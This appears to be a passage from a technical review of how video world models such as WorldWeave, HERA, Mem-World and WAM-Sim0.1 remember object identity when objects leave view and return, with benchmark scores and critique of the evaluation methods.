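A model may accurately reproduce a place it returns to without using the particular frame it retrieved, because any frame from a similar landscape might have helped. *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?* (2026) describes a test for this that uses 1,000 cases from Minecraft. The test replaces the retrieved content with a frame from another place on the same route, a frame from a different landscape, an average of the retrieved frames, or zeros. If the model depends on the exact view, each replacement should make its output worse.

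The same method could test identity. Suppose a stored frame shows a cup with a small blue mark, and an unmarked cup to its right. An experimenter could swap the cups in that frame and leave everything else the same. If the marked cup then appeared on the right when the camera returned, the model would be using the stored frame to determine which cup goes where. If the output didn't change, the model would not be using that information.

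### A world stored as geometry

*WorldWeave* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stores a three-dimensional scene instead of old frames. The stored scene includes the height of the terrain, the layout of each region, and a separate record of each object's identity, shape and position. When the user chooses a camera path, a program calculates the distance from the camera to the nearest surface at each pixel. A video generator, MiniMax H3, turns these depth images into video, guided by text or reference pictures. The finished video doesn't change the stored scene, so errors in one video can't carry over into the next.

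A house that goes out of view has the same shape and position when it returns, because the depth images specify both. Its appearance is more likely to change, because the generator receives depths but not the identities in the object records. If two cups of the same shape but different colours swapped places, the stored scene would record the swap, but the depth images would stay the same.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues tested memory with 40% of their 120 tasks, in which the camera path makes a chosen object disappear and return. A language model examines one frame per second and checks that the object was completely absent. It then compares the object before and after the absence, grading identity, structure, neighbouring objects and texture from 1 to 5. An identity grade of 1 means that the object was replaced or is unrecognisable, and it reduces the score for the whole comparison to 1. A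 video scores 0 if the object does not both disappear and return.

| Model | Memory score (maximum 5) | Camera score (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|
| WorldWeave | 2.30 | 72.3 |
| Echo-WM | 2.21 | 63.5 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 2.14 | 69.8 |
| Kling 3.0 | 2.09 | 59.3 |
| MiniMax H3 without stored geometry | 0.44 | 50.8 |

WorldWeave scored about five times as high as the same generator without the stored scene. Part of this gain may come from WorldWeave following the camera path better, since a video without a disappearance and return scores 0. Its lead over Echo-WM is too small to be strong evidence that it is better. When Huang, Jiang and colleagues generated five scenes with five random seeds each, the average memory score ranged from 0.70 to 1.75 depending on the seed.

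The individual scores from that experiment are more informative about identity. Eight of the 25 videos scored 0, which means the required disappearance and return did not occur. Seven of the other 17 scored exactly 1, which is possible under the scoring rules only if every comparison received the lowest grade for identity. These seven include all five videos of a forest scene. The language model may have graded too strictly, but its grades suggest that correct geometry often isn't enough to make a returning object recognisably the same.

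On a scale of 1 to 5 for whether objects kept their identity, shape and number, people gave WorldWeave an average of 4.73 and Echo-WM an average of 3.42. However, Huang, Jiang and colleagues chose the 20 cases for this study partly by automatic scores and visual screening, so they may not be typical.

Unlike LoopBench, these tests assess particular objects, but only stationary ones. Huang, Jiang and colleagues say their current focus is static geometry, and they leave moving objects and long-term memory of appearance to future work.

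### Giving V-JEPA 2 easier access to earlier frames

*HERA* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds memory to V-JEPA 2's latent predictor. It keeps the encoders and predictor blocks frozen and trains a small adapter with 3 million parameters. The adapter condenses the input frames into 196 memory vectors, 96 of which come from the earliest frames. Twelve more vectors, called memory registers, collect information from this memory at two points inside the predictor, which can then use them alongside its normal input.

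The memory contains only information from frames the predictor already receives, so it does not give the predictor a longer record of the past. Any benefit must come from making that information easier to use or from the extra training.

Yuan and colleagues trained the adapter on 14,000 videos from another physics dataset and tested it on IntPhys 2. Accuracy rose from 52.57% to 54.35%, a small gain of nine pairs (from 266 to 275 of 506). Both results are close to chance. Five other memory designs scored between 52.77% and 53.56%.

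The gain was larger in the immutability condition, the benchmark's closest test of identity. With a fixed camera, accuracy in this condition rose from 46.15% (24 of 52 pairs) to 63.46% (33 of 52). But Yuan and colleagues chose the best input length separately for each model and each group of videos, which makes differences in small groups less reliable.

HERA's results on IntPhys 2 are more relevant to objects than the LoopBench results, though IntPhys 2 doesn't test whether a model can tell two similar-looking objects apart. Yuan and colleagues say they don't assume that each memory vector represents a stable object, so HERA has no equivalent of a slot that stays assigned to one object.

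### Attaching a memory to one object

Robots need remembered objects to remain usable in the model's predictions. *Mem-World* (2026) describes a world model for robot manipulation and tests whether it preserves objects and their destinations when they come back into view. It compares robot control programs' success rates inside the model with their success rates on a real robot. Across five tasks, the correlation was 0.97, versus 0.85 for an earlier model, Ctrl-World. In one task, Ctrl-World distorted a fork so badly that the simulated robot couldn't finish grasping it.

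This is good evidence that Mem-World's predictions are useful for comparing control programs, though success rates were generally lower in the model than in reality. It is weaker evidence of identity persistence, because a model that confuses two similar-looking forks can still predict the right success rate if the task accepts either.

*WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), a driving simulator, explicitly links each stored view to one object. When a vehicle or other road user first appears, the simulator stores its appearance under a track number. Two identical white vans get different numbers, so the simulator can keep their records apart as long as each number stays with the right van. The simulator never overwrites a stored appearance. This protects the record from errors in later generated frames, but the record also doesn't change if a van is damaged or its doors open.
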